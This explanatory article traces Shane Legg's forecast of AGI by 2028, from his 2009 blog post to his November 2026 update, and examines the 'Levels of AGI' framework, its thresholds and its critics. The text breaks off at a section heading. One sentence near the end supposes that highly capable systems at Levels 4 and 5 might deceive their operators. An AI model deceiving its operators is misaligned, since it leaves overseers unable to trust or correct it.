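# Shane Legg's forecast of AGI by 2028 and the "Levels of AGI" framework

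## Shane Legg's forecast from 2009 to 2026

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Legg helped to popularise the term in the 2000s, when most researchers were building programs that each did one job. For almost as long, he has forecast that AGI will arrive by 2028, usually with a probability of 50%. He raised the probability to 65% in November 2026.

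Legg also co-wrote "Levels of AGI" (2023), a framework that ranks AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It offers one way to judge whether his forecast has come true. Over seventeen years, Legg has stated that forecast as an average, as a most likely year and as an even chance, and he has also changed how he words the deadline.

### The 2009 blog post

The earliest full statement of the forecast is Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), an annual review of predictions on his personal blog, Vetta Project. Fernhout (2009) quoted it in a mailing-list message on 8 December, so Legg must have published it in the first week or so of that month. Legg wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and had also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened. He now wanted to be more precise. His single most likely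 year was still 2025, but his expected value, the probability-weighted average, was 2028. His 90% credibility region ran from 2018 to 2036. He explained that the average was later than 2025 because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic.

Legg first plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and extended the line to 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. (The first machine to pass 10^18 on the standard benchmark, Frontier, did so in 2022.) He concluded that computing power would probably not be the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. To answer it, he drew on neuroscience. The brain seemed to use a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, that researchers already understood fairly well. The cortex was much harder to understand,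 and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years, but he guessed that machine learning would produce a working substitute within ten.

In the comments, Carl Shulman objected to Legg's confidence. He argued that anyone who puts 90% on an eighteen-year window, in this case one ending in 2036, needs a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagree, and he named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted that selection bias was likely. He wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right." Shulman's objection is fair, and Legg's reply does not really answer it, because agreement among a handful of like-minded colleagues is weak support for so narrow a range.

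### Two forecasts from 2011

In 2011 Legg answered an emailed questionnaire about risks from AI. Asked to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The second of these is the "50% by 2028" forecast that people now associate with him.

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his AGI prediction unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, the same two numbers he had given a year earlier, and it assumed that nothing "crazy" would happen, such as a nuclear war.

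Legg's post gave a mean of 2028 but no median, which is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The two can differ because a few late dates can make the mean much later. For example, if someone thinks AGI will arrive in 2020, 2022 or 2042 with equal probability, the mean is 2028, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2022 is two in three.

The log-normal shape makes it possible to work the median out. A waiting time has a log-normal distribution when its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. The waiting time can then never fall below zero, and it has a longer tail on the late side than on the early side. If the bell curve has centre μ and standard deviation σ, then:

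- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Multiplying the mean to the power 2/3 by the mode to the power 1/3 cancels σ and leaves the median. Counted from the start of 2012, Legg's mean lies 16 years ahead and his mode 13, so

median = 16^(2/3) × 13^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years,

which falls in early December 2026. The same two numbers give a σ of about 0.37, and with it a probability of about 57% that AGI arrives by the start of 2028. The curve was therefore somewhat more optimistic than the slogan.

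Legg named no starting point, so beginning the count in 2012 is an assumption, though counting from 2000 instead moves the median by less than two weeks. There is some evidence that he counted from the time of writing. A log-normal that starts in 2010, with the same mean and mode, has a shortest 90% interval of about 2018 to 2037, very close to the region he gave in 2009. Whether "2028" means the beginning or the middle of the year matters more. If Legg meant the middle of each year, the median moves to the middle of 2027 and the chance of AGI by the start of 2028 drops to about 54%.

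The tail is harder to reconcile. On the 2011 curve, the 10% and 90% points fall near 2021 and 2036. In the questionnaire, Legg put the 90% point at 2050, fourteen years later. His three answers there also roughly fit a log-normal, but it is about twice as wide, with a mean near 2033 and a mode near 2021. So within a single year he published two distributions that are similar in the middle but different almost everywhere else. Perhaps he was giving round numbers in the questionnaire. The choice of distribution affects how much a miss would count against him. The probability of still not having AGI at the start of 2040 is roughly one in twenty on the blog's curve and about one in five on the questionnaire answers.

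### The "proto-AGI" forecast and Gato

In his post of 31 December 2011, Legg also said he expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of it learnt rather than programmed, which could also solve a range of simple problems, including some that were new to it.

When the eight years were up, readers returned to the post to ask how close the field had come. One answered that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed separately, but nobody, to their knowledge, had tried to combine them. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single neural network that could hold a conversation, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some readers took it as confirmation of the prediction. One put the delay at three years, counting to November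 2022, although DeepMind had first published the work in May of that year. Another thought Gato came surprisingly close to the prediction, and that a team that had really tried could have built something good enough in 2019.

Legg got the date wrong. He forecast that he would see such a system, and none existed in 2019, although the suggestion that somebody could have built one by then may well be right. He was close on the substance, but Gato did not process sound, which was on his list, and its developers trained it further before it took on tasks unlike those it already knew. People still disagreed about whether Legg had been right, even though he had written down a date and a list of abilities, which is more than most forecasters do.

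### The interviews of 2023 and 2025

By October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the forecast no longer looked eccentric. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the 2011 post to Legg and asked how he had arrived at the forecast so early. Legg traced the belief to about 2001 and to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, though his blog posts put the start at 1999. He took from Kurzweil the claims that computers would keep getting exponentially faster for several decades and that the amount of data in the world would grow at a similar pace.

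Legg also argued that more computation and data make algorithms that can use them more valuable, so people look harder for such algorithms. Better algorithms in turn make the computation and data more valuable, which draws in further investment. He thought it should become possible during the 2020s to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually make AGI possible. In 2023 he thought that training on this scale had become possible.

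This is a good argument for expecting rapid progress in the 2020s, and it has held up well, but it is a weaker argument for 2028. A forecaster can use trends in computing and data to estimate roughly when training will pass the scale of a human lifetime, but has to judge how long it will then take to get to AGI. Legg seemed to accept this when he told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and that he would not be surprised if it took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems.

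Two years later, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg told the mathematician Hannah Fry that he still gave even odds by 2028, and added that the prediction was on his blog from 2009. However, the 2009 post gives 2028 as an expected value, and the even odds first appear in the 2011 questionnaire. By 2025 he was calling the event "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He guessed that it was about two years away, but said it could be one or five. "Full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human cognition including its rarest achievements, might follow three to six years after that.

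### September 2026

On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its consequences. Legg is its managing editor and one of its three directors, alongside his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google's James Manyika. In their launch essay, the three wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and that they expected those gaps to close soon (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

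The launch came during a debate over whether AGI had already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature. He thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He also stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an account of the interview by 凤凰网科技 on the Chinese news site ifeng.

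### What "by 2028" means

"By 2028" can mean by the start of 2028 or by the end of it, a year later. Legg's remarks support both readings. He joked to Patel that when 2029 came, somebody would tell him he had been wrong, which makes sense only if his forecast ran to the end of 2028. But in December 2025 he told Fry that minimal AGI was probably about two years away, which would put it around the end of 2027. "Before 2028" unambiguously means by 31 December 2027, the same deadline as the stricter reading of "by 2028".

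On the 2011 curve, the extra year raised the probability from about 57% to 64%. It makes a much bigger difference now that the deadline is so close.

### The update of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, ten weeks after the launch of the institute, Legg raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which had been 50%. In replies on X, he first put it at over 50%, and then at 65%.

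The size of this change depends on what he previously meant by "by 2028." If he meant the start of the year, he raised his probability by fifteen percentage points. If he meant the end of the year, he also moved the deadline twelve months earlier, so his probability for the end of 2028 must now be above 65%.

The move looks bigger when compared with Legg's 2011 forecast. A forecaster who keeps the same probability curve has to lower the odds for a given deadline as time passes without AGI, because fewer possible dates remain before it. The table applies this to Legg's 2011 curve, again counted from the start of 2012. The last two columns show the chance the curve gives each deadline, given that AGI had not arrived when he spoke.

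| Date | Legg's figure | 2011 curve: by the start of 2028 | 2011 curve: by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 42% | 51% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 26% | 37% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | 17% | 30% |
| November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | 15% | 28% |

In 2023 Legg was still almost exactly on his old curve, if he meant the end of 2028. By September 2026 he was far above it on either reading, though he still gave the same number. Fry praised his consistency, and he has kept to the same year, but to keep saying 50% as the time ran down, he must have been growing more confident that AGI was near. Most of the gap between the 15% that the 2011 curve would leave today and the 65% he now gives therefore opened before November, during the years when he was telling interviewers that his forecast hadn't changed.

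## How the Levels of AGI framework ranks AI systems

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which Legg co-wrote with seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an AGI with a scale. The scale is modeled on the levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss partly self-driving cars without first agreeing on what a self-driving car is. It is meant to provide a similar common language for comparing AI models, assessing their risks and measuring progress.

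The paper first appeared online in November 2023, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it in 2024 as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Both names refer to the same level, and many articles still use the old one.

### The six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. They argued that a good definition should measure both generality and performance, and should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint. It should also rest on real-world tasks that people value, which they call ecological validity. The other three principles matter most for judging a forecast, because they determine which shortcomings can count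 against a system.

The "Levels of AGI" framework ranks AI systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. The framework uses this criterion because scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness, whereas they can test whether a system completes a task. Under this principle, a sceptic who calls a system a mere imitation must name something it fails to do.

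**Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Cognitive tasks here are non-physical ones. A robot body would make a system more general, but AGI does not require one, so "Levels of AGI" would not require a test such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed. The framework does require metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The paper also allows that a system might need experience of the physical world to master some cognitive tasks. In that case a body would help the system reach AGI but would still not be part of the definition.

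The framework ranks systems by their potential rather than their deployment, so a system qualifies once somebody has shown that it can do the tasks. It need not be on sale or have replaced any workers, since laws, costs or safety worries could delay both. A system that existed only inside a laboratory on 31 December 2027 could make Legg's forecast true, although outsiders might have trouble finding out.

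"Levels of AGI" does not apply this last principle consistently. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best images. It then recommends that benchmarks measure deployed performance rather than idealised performance. Anyone rating a system would have to decide whether to test it as used by its developers or by ordinary users, and that choice could change the level it receives.

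### Performance and generality

The framework is a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance, and it has two values, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples below come from the "Levels of AGI" paper and are from 2023 and early 2024.

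| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
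| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles for Levels 2 to 4 refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. The paper's example is writing in English, where the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in the language. Without this rule, a program that wrote Finnish badly would beat the 99th percentile of adults, because far fewer than 1% of the world's adults can write Finnish.

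The rule also makes the general column more demanding than it looks. Nobody can match the average translator, the average accountant and the average chess player at their respective skills. If the list of tasks includes many specialised skills, a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any living person. "Levels of AGI" sometimes departs from this rule. It justifies DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that its pictures were better than most people could draw, when the right comparison was with people who can draw.

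In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. No suitable test existed, so the rating was based on published descriptions and the authors' own experience of using the systems. It applies only to the models of that time. In a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris (2024) added that such models reached the Expert level on some narrow tasks, and expected AGI systems to keep developing unevenly.

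### Why autonomy is separate

The paper has another scale, for how much a person leaves to the machine. At Autonomy Level 0 the human does everything. The AI then becomes a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, and at Level 5 it is an agent that acts on its own. (The "expert" of this scale has nothing to do with Expert AGI.)

More capable systems make higher autonomy workable. "Levels of AGI" suggests that full autonomy would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, partly because an agent working alone must know when to consult a person. But designers and users choose how much autonomy to allow, and they may have good reasons to allow little, such as safety or teaching. A system can be an AGI even if it waits for instructions and checks every step with its user, and working unsupervised for days doesn't make an agent an AGI. OpenAI's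 charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems".

### What the paper leaves undecided

Morris and colleagues called for a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They did not build one because they thought the work was too complex for a single paper and needed people from many organisations and disciplines.

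"Levels of AGI" contains no list of tasks. It also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as metacognitive tasks, which it earlier calls a prerequisite for generality. It doesn't settle whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI. That choice could move the threshold over time. If the typical accountant works with an AI assistant, and testers allow it, the performance of the 50th percentile accountant rises as AI improves.

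The framework's largest omission is an exact pass mark. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, and testers may assume that a system has reached a level if it passes "the majority" of the benchmark at that level. But in a footnote, the authors say they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people have gaps too. They hesitate to set a fixed rule, such as 90%. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, they say, a tester need only find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform.

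A hypothetical example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 85 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. On 60 of those 85, it also reaches the 90th percentile, but it never reaches the 99th. It does about as well as an unskilled person on ten other tasks and fails the remaining five, which almost any adult can do.

| Tasks a system must pass at a level | Highest level the system reaches |
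|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | Expert AGI |
| 61 to 85 | Competent AGI |
| 86 to 95 | Emerging AGI |
| 96 to 100 | None |

The system is an Expert AGI if the pass mark is a simple majority, but it drops two levels to Emerging AGI if the pass mark is 90%, because 85 tasks are not enough for Competent. On a strict reading of the disproof rule, it has no level whatever the pass mark, because there are five things it cannot do that people typically can, and five is "several".

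The simple majority is hard to reconcile with "a very high percentage". "Levels of AGI" does not follow the strict disproof rule either, because it places the ChatGPT of 2023 at Level 1 even though that system could not reliably count the letters in a word and had many other failings that a schoolchild would notice. Emerging AGI is therefore the rating closest to the paper's own practice, though it seems an odd rating for a system that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on most of the tasks.

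Morris returned to the problem with a partly different team in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the floor of a system's general capability determines its level, however strong its best abilities are. This counts strongly against the simple majority, which would allow up to 49 failures. But they also described weak spots below the floor, so the floor cannot be the system's worst result. They gave no rule for how many weak spots a system may have before its floor drops.

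### Objections to the percentiles and the tasks

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides choices about which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort are meant. The framework only partly specifies which humans. "Skilled adults" in programming could mean everyone who has ever written a working program or only people who program for a living, and the 50th percentile is very different in the two groups.

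The 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues lets evaluators choose the comparison group to suit their purpose. Data on ordinary adults are easier to obtain, while experts make a better comparison where safety or jobs are at stake. That is reasonable for describing a model, but a forecast needs one group, fixed in advance, because the choice of group can change the results. For example, the paper places Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about two standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and about one below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The mathematics average came from people who had qualified for the contest, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the puzzle average came from non-experts. If both averages had come from ordinary adults, the gap between the model's two results would have been much larger.

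The choice of tasks has drawn more criticism. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, specifies a fixed set of abilities to test, which the framework lacks. They took the set from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human intelligence, and they compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. Because the set is fixed, others can check a system's score. Morris and colleagues had cautioned in 2023 that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, and that a good score may not carry over to real work.

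Practical tasks avoid that difficulty but are hard to list. Morris and colleagues (2026) note that psychological theories divide cognition into ten or twenty broad abilities, whereas a US database of occupations has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. With a 90% pass mark, a system could fail 23 of the US activities or about 1,400 of the European skills and still pass. Google DeepMind has since chosen the psychological approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents its framework of ten mental faculties.

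Any list also reflects somebody's view of what matters. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", in which the result depends partly on who does the measuring. Morris and colleagues would accept much of this, since they ask for tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons, but they do not say whose values should prevail when people disagree. They sensibly want to involve many organisations, but they name nobody who could decide when the list is complete.

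*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Benchmarks measure skill, and enough training data can make a system skilled without making it able to reason about anything new. The framework partly answers this by including learning new skills among its tasks and by letting testers add tasks that developers have not seen. Burnell and colleagues go further and recommend private test questions. These measures work only if testers use them, because a system could reach the required percentiles on a benchmark of familiar tasks without showing that it can reason about new ones.

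According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework for treating generality as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. Their criticism is right about the grid but less so about the underlying definition, which treats generality as a range of tasks that can be larger or smaller. Gabriel later joined Morris as an author of the 2026 paper, which recommends publishing a system's results task by task. These results would show where a system is weak, but somebody would still have to decide how many weaknesses an AGI may have.

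## Which level the forecast refers to

Legg's forecast most closely matches Competent AGI, Level 2 of the framework, and he has co-written two papers that make this connection. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues describe his idea of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They call Competent AGI "probably the best catch-all" for several existing definitions, including his.

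Because this level is a catch-all, definitions fit it only loosely. Morris and colleagues also put Mustafa Suleyman's definition there. Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. When Hannah Fry raised a similar test with Legg in 2025, he called it a rather narrow view and said that many people would struggle to pass.

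*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI might develop beyond human level, is more direct. Legg is its last author. Its glossary equates "(Minimal)" AGI with "Competent AGI" and describes it as about as intelligent as the median human on cognitive tasks. But Genewein and colleagues call their definitions informal and leave aside exactly which tasks and which humans they mean. They also place AGI at about the median performance of today's humans, whereas Competent AGI in the "Levels of AGI" framework has to match the median *skilled* adult.

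### Minimal and full AGI

Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that a system reaches minimal AGI when it no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. He chose this bar because a lower one would let a system pass while failing at things we expect of anybody, and many people would fail a much higher one, even though we regard people as generally intelligent.

Legg expected full AGI three to six years later and within a decade. It would also be capable of feats such as developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg keeps it separate because a developer could build a machine with typical human abilities without knowing how to produce extraordinary ones.

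The framework has no level for full AGI, which has to match the best humans. Full AGI must lie above Exceptional AGI, which only requires performance in the top 1%. Among 100,000 physicists, a thousand are in the top 1%, and very few of those are comparable to Einstein. Full AGI falls slightly short of Level 5, which requires outperforming all humans.

Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI has two stages. Testers first give the system a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how well people typically do. If it fails any of them, it is not an AGI. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two, or somewhat longer, searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may use any method, including looking inside the system. If the team finds no such task, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for practical purposes.

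He had described nearly the same test to Patel in October 2023, with a comprehensive set of tasks followed by a deliberate search for failures. By 2025 he had added the rough time limit and the access to the system's internals, but he had not changed the level of performance required. Access makes the test harder to pass, while the time limit makes it easier, because a failure that takes a year to find would not count.

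The test is supposed to detect ordinary human abilities, but the rule against any failure is so strict that almost nobody would pass. If "typically" means that 95% of adults can do each task, the average adult would fail 250 tasks in a set of 5,000. If it means 99.9%, the average adult would still fail five. Testers could relax the rule by counting only failures that persist over repeated attempts, but they would still be asking more of the machine than of any one person.

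The disproof rule in "Levels of AGI" uses a version of the same search, but its pass mark is probably below 100%, whereas Legg's test allows no failures.

### Contracts and card games

Minimal AGI and Competent AGI differ in which people the system is compared with and in how many failures are allowed. Drafting a contract, which most adults cannot do well, shows the first difference. To count as competent at this task, a system must match the median person who can do it well, in practice a lawyer. For minimal AGI, Legg's testers would leave the task out or accept a draft as good as a layperson's.

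Minimal AGI and Competent AGI also differ in whether a system may fail some tasks. One of Legg's examples of general ability is learning a card game that somebody has just made up. Nearly all adults can do this, so "skilled adults" and "typical people" are almost the same group, and both thresholds require about the same performance. A system that cannot learn the game could still be a Competent AGI if it did well enough on other tasks, but it would not be a minimal AGI.

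Learning a new skill is a complicated example because it is a metacognitive task, and Morris and colleagues left open whether such tasks should be required. Another of Legg's examples avoids this problem. In a photo of a red car and a blue car, people can usually tell which car is bigger, even if it looks smaller because it is farther away. Failing this task alone would disqualify a system from being minimal AGI, but not from being Competent AGI, for which it is one task among many.

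A system could therefore meet either threshold without the other. If it drafted contracts, audited accounts and wrote software as well as the median professional but could not compare the two cars, it could be a Competent AGI but not a minimal one. If it could do everything an ordinary adult can but had no specialist skills, it would be a minimal AGI, but not a Competent one if specialist tasks made up much of the benchmark, as they would in one based on the European list of about 14,000 skills.

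Developers are unlikely to build an all-rounder that lacks professional skills. In 2025 Legg expected them to take a few years to fix a long tail of everyday weaknesses, and he expected their systems to reach professional level or beyond in fields such as coding and mathematics over the same period. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. If they are right, a system that passes Legg's test will almost certainly be a Competent AGI too, but a Competent AGI may still have everyday weaknesses that Legg's testers would find. Anyone who judges the forecast by the Competent AGI threshold could therefore declare it fulfilled before Legg would.

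### The cognitive framework of March 2026

A third yardstick is the cognitive framework by Burnell and colleagues, which Legg also co-wrote. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties. The list is broader than "Levels of AGI" in one respect, since generation includes control of a body or robotic limbs.

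Testers would give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. They would keep the questions private, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and results. A sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty.

The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to a US high-school diploma. This group is slightly more select than people in general, but far less select than adults who have a particular professional skill. The table compares a profile above the sample's median on all ten faculties with the other two thresholds.

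| | Minimal AGI | Competent AGI | Above the median on all ten faculties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Typical people | Adults with the relevant skill | Adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Drafting a contract | No better than a layperson | As well as the median lawyer | Legal knowledge is a small part of the memory score |
| Learning a new card game | Essential | One task among many, unless testers make it compulsory | Part of the learning score |
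| Effect of one failure | Disqualifies the system | Usually none | Usually none |

On these two examples, the cognitive framework is the most lenient of the three. Most of the sample would know little contract law, so a system would not need to know much to beat them. Because testers would combine many results into one score for each faculty, a strong average could hide an inability to learn card games.

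But a system has to beat the median on all ten faculties, which most people could not do. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. The real share would be higher because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but it would still be well below half.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system with this profile would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample and would probably do well in many real-world settings, but they do not say that it would be an AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on every faculty, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. But they say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The profile can therefore be used to rule systems out, as in the first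 stage of Legg's test, but somebody would still have to search for failures that don't show up in an average.

### Whether the target has moved

In 2009 and 2011, Legg forecast "human-level" AGI. He now forecasts "minimal" AGI, which sounds easier. Either he has given the same target a more precise name, or he has narrowed it as the date approached.

Legg's definition gives good reason to think that the target stayed the same. He defined it in almost identical words in 2023 and 2025, calling it "AGI" in the first interview and using "AGI" and "minimal AGI" interchangeably in the second. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, also traced the definition to his work from 2008, before either blog post. His separate, later date for full AGI is weaker evidence, because although it makes the forecast clearer, a forecaster who wanted to narrow the target would also add one.

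Legg's statements about the consequences of AGI are the best evidence for narrowing. In 2023 he told Patel that human-level AI would be "economically transformative", because machines could then do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people do in the economy. In 2025 he told Fry that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world, since the typical person is not a Mozart or an Einstein. But the economy depends on lawyers and engineers as well as typical people, so the machine he described in 2023 seems more skilled than minimal AGI.

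Legg's definition could cover both machines. "The cognitive things people can typically do" may mean what a typical person can do, or what people can typically do in their own occupations. Under the second meaning, drafting contracts counts because lawyers can typically do it. The 2023 remark fits the second meaning better, but Legg clearly meant the first in 2025, when he explained that a much higher bar would exclude many people. He may have narrowed the target without changing the definition.

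However, the change in tone about the economy is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same 2025 interview, Legg suggested that within a few years a company that once needed 100 software engineers might need only 20. He evidently expected AI to have large economic effects whether or not minimal AGI had arrived, but he denied that matching a typical person would be enough to transform the world.

The level Legg had in mind in 2009 is harder to determine. He told Fry that he had proposed "AGI" as the name of a field of research, that other people then began using it for a kind of machine, and that perhaps he should have defined it at the time. The formal measure of intelligence in his 2008 thesis has no point marked "human level". It scores an agent by its average performance across all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones, and the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference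 computer. Legg told Patel that this problem had led him to use human intelligence as a more natural reference point.

Legg has probably kept the same target since at least 2023. His 2009 target, "human-level", was too vague for anyone to show that he has lowered it since.

### How far the threshold moves the date

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That range, late 2028 to late 2029, is close to Legg's forecast, but Hassabis has a much harder target, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

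In Legg's terms, this is full AGI. In December 2025 he guessed that minimal AGI would arrive around the end of 2027 and full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, so the two founders' forecasts for full AGI were between one and five years apart. The difference may be smaller now that Legg has become more optimistic about minimal AGI. Passing the Einstein Test alone would not satisfy Legg, because a system could derive general relativity and still be unable to compare the two cars.

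Morris and colleagues took the new name for Level 4, Exceptional AGI, from Shah and colleagues' 2025 Google DeepMind technical paper on AGI safety. Morris and colleagues expect extreme risks to emerge mainly at Levels 4 and 5, where a system that outperforms its operators across a wide range of tasks might also deceive them. They also match OpenAI's definition of AGI to Level 4. Legg's forecast concerns a system about two levels below that, so his 65% is not the probability that a Level 4 system will exist before 2028.

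The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date, from an April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

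The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

Because the 2050 date is conditional, the experts' figures imply only a 40% chance of agreement by then (half of 80%). Their overall probability of agreement reaches 50% around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions.

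The LEAP definition resembles Expert AGI, but the system must also be on sale, affordable, strong in every relevant occupation and recognised by most of the panel. A footnote on the institute's page gives an even harder definition, which requires the system to exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The experts may also be less optimistic than Legg. They answered before OpenAI's agents solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem in September, so they might give earlier dates now.

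Forecasts from the same experts can vary widely with the threshold. In the same survey, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier, twenty years before the panel's median date for AGI.

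## Whether the systems of late 2026 meet the threshold, and who could decide

In September 2026, two prominent people in the AI industry said AGI had arrived. Published test results support this claim for some kinds of task, but nobody has tested any system on the full range of tasks that Competent AGI or minimal AGI would require.

### The claims of September 2026

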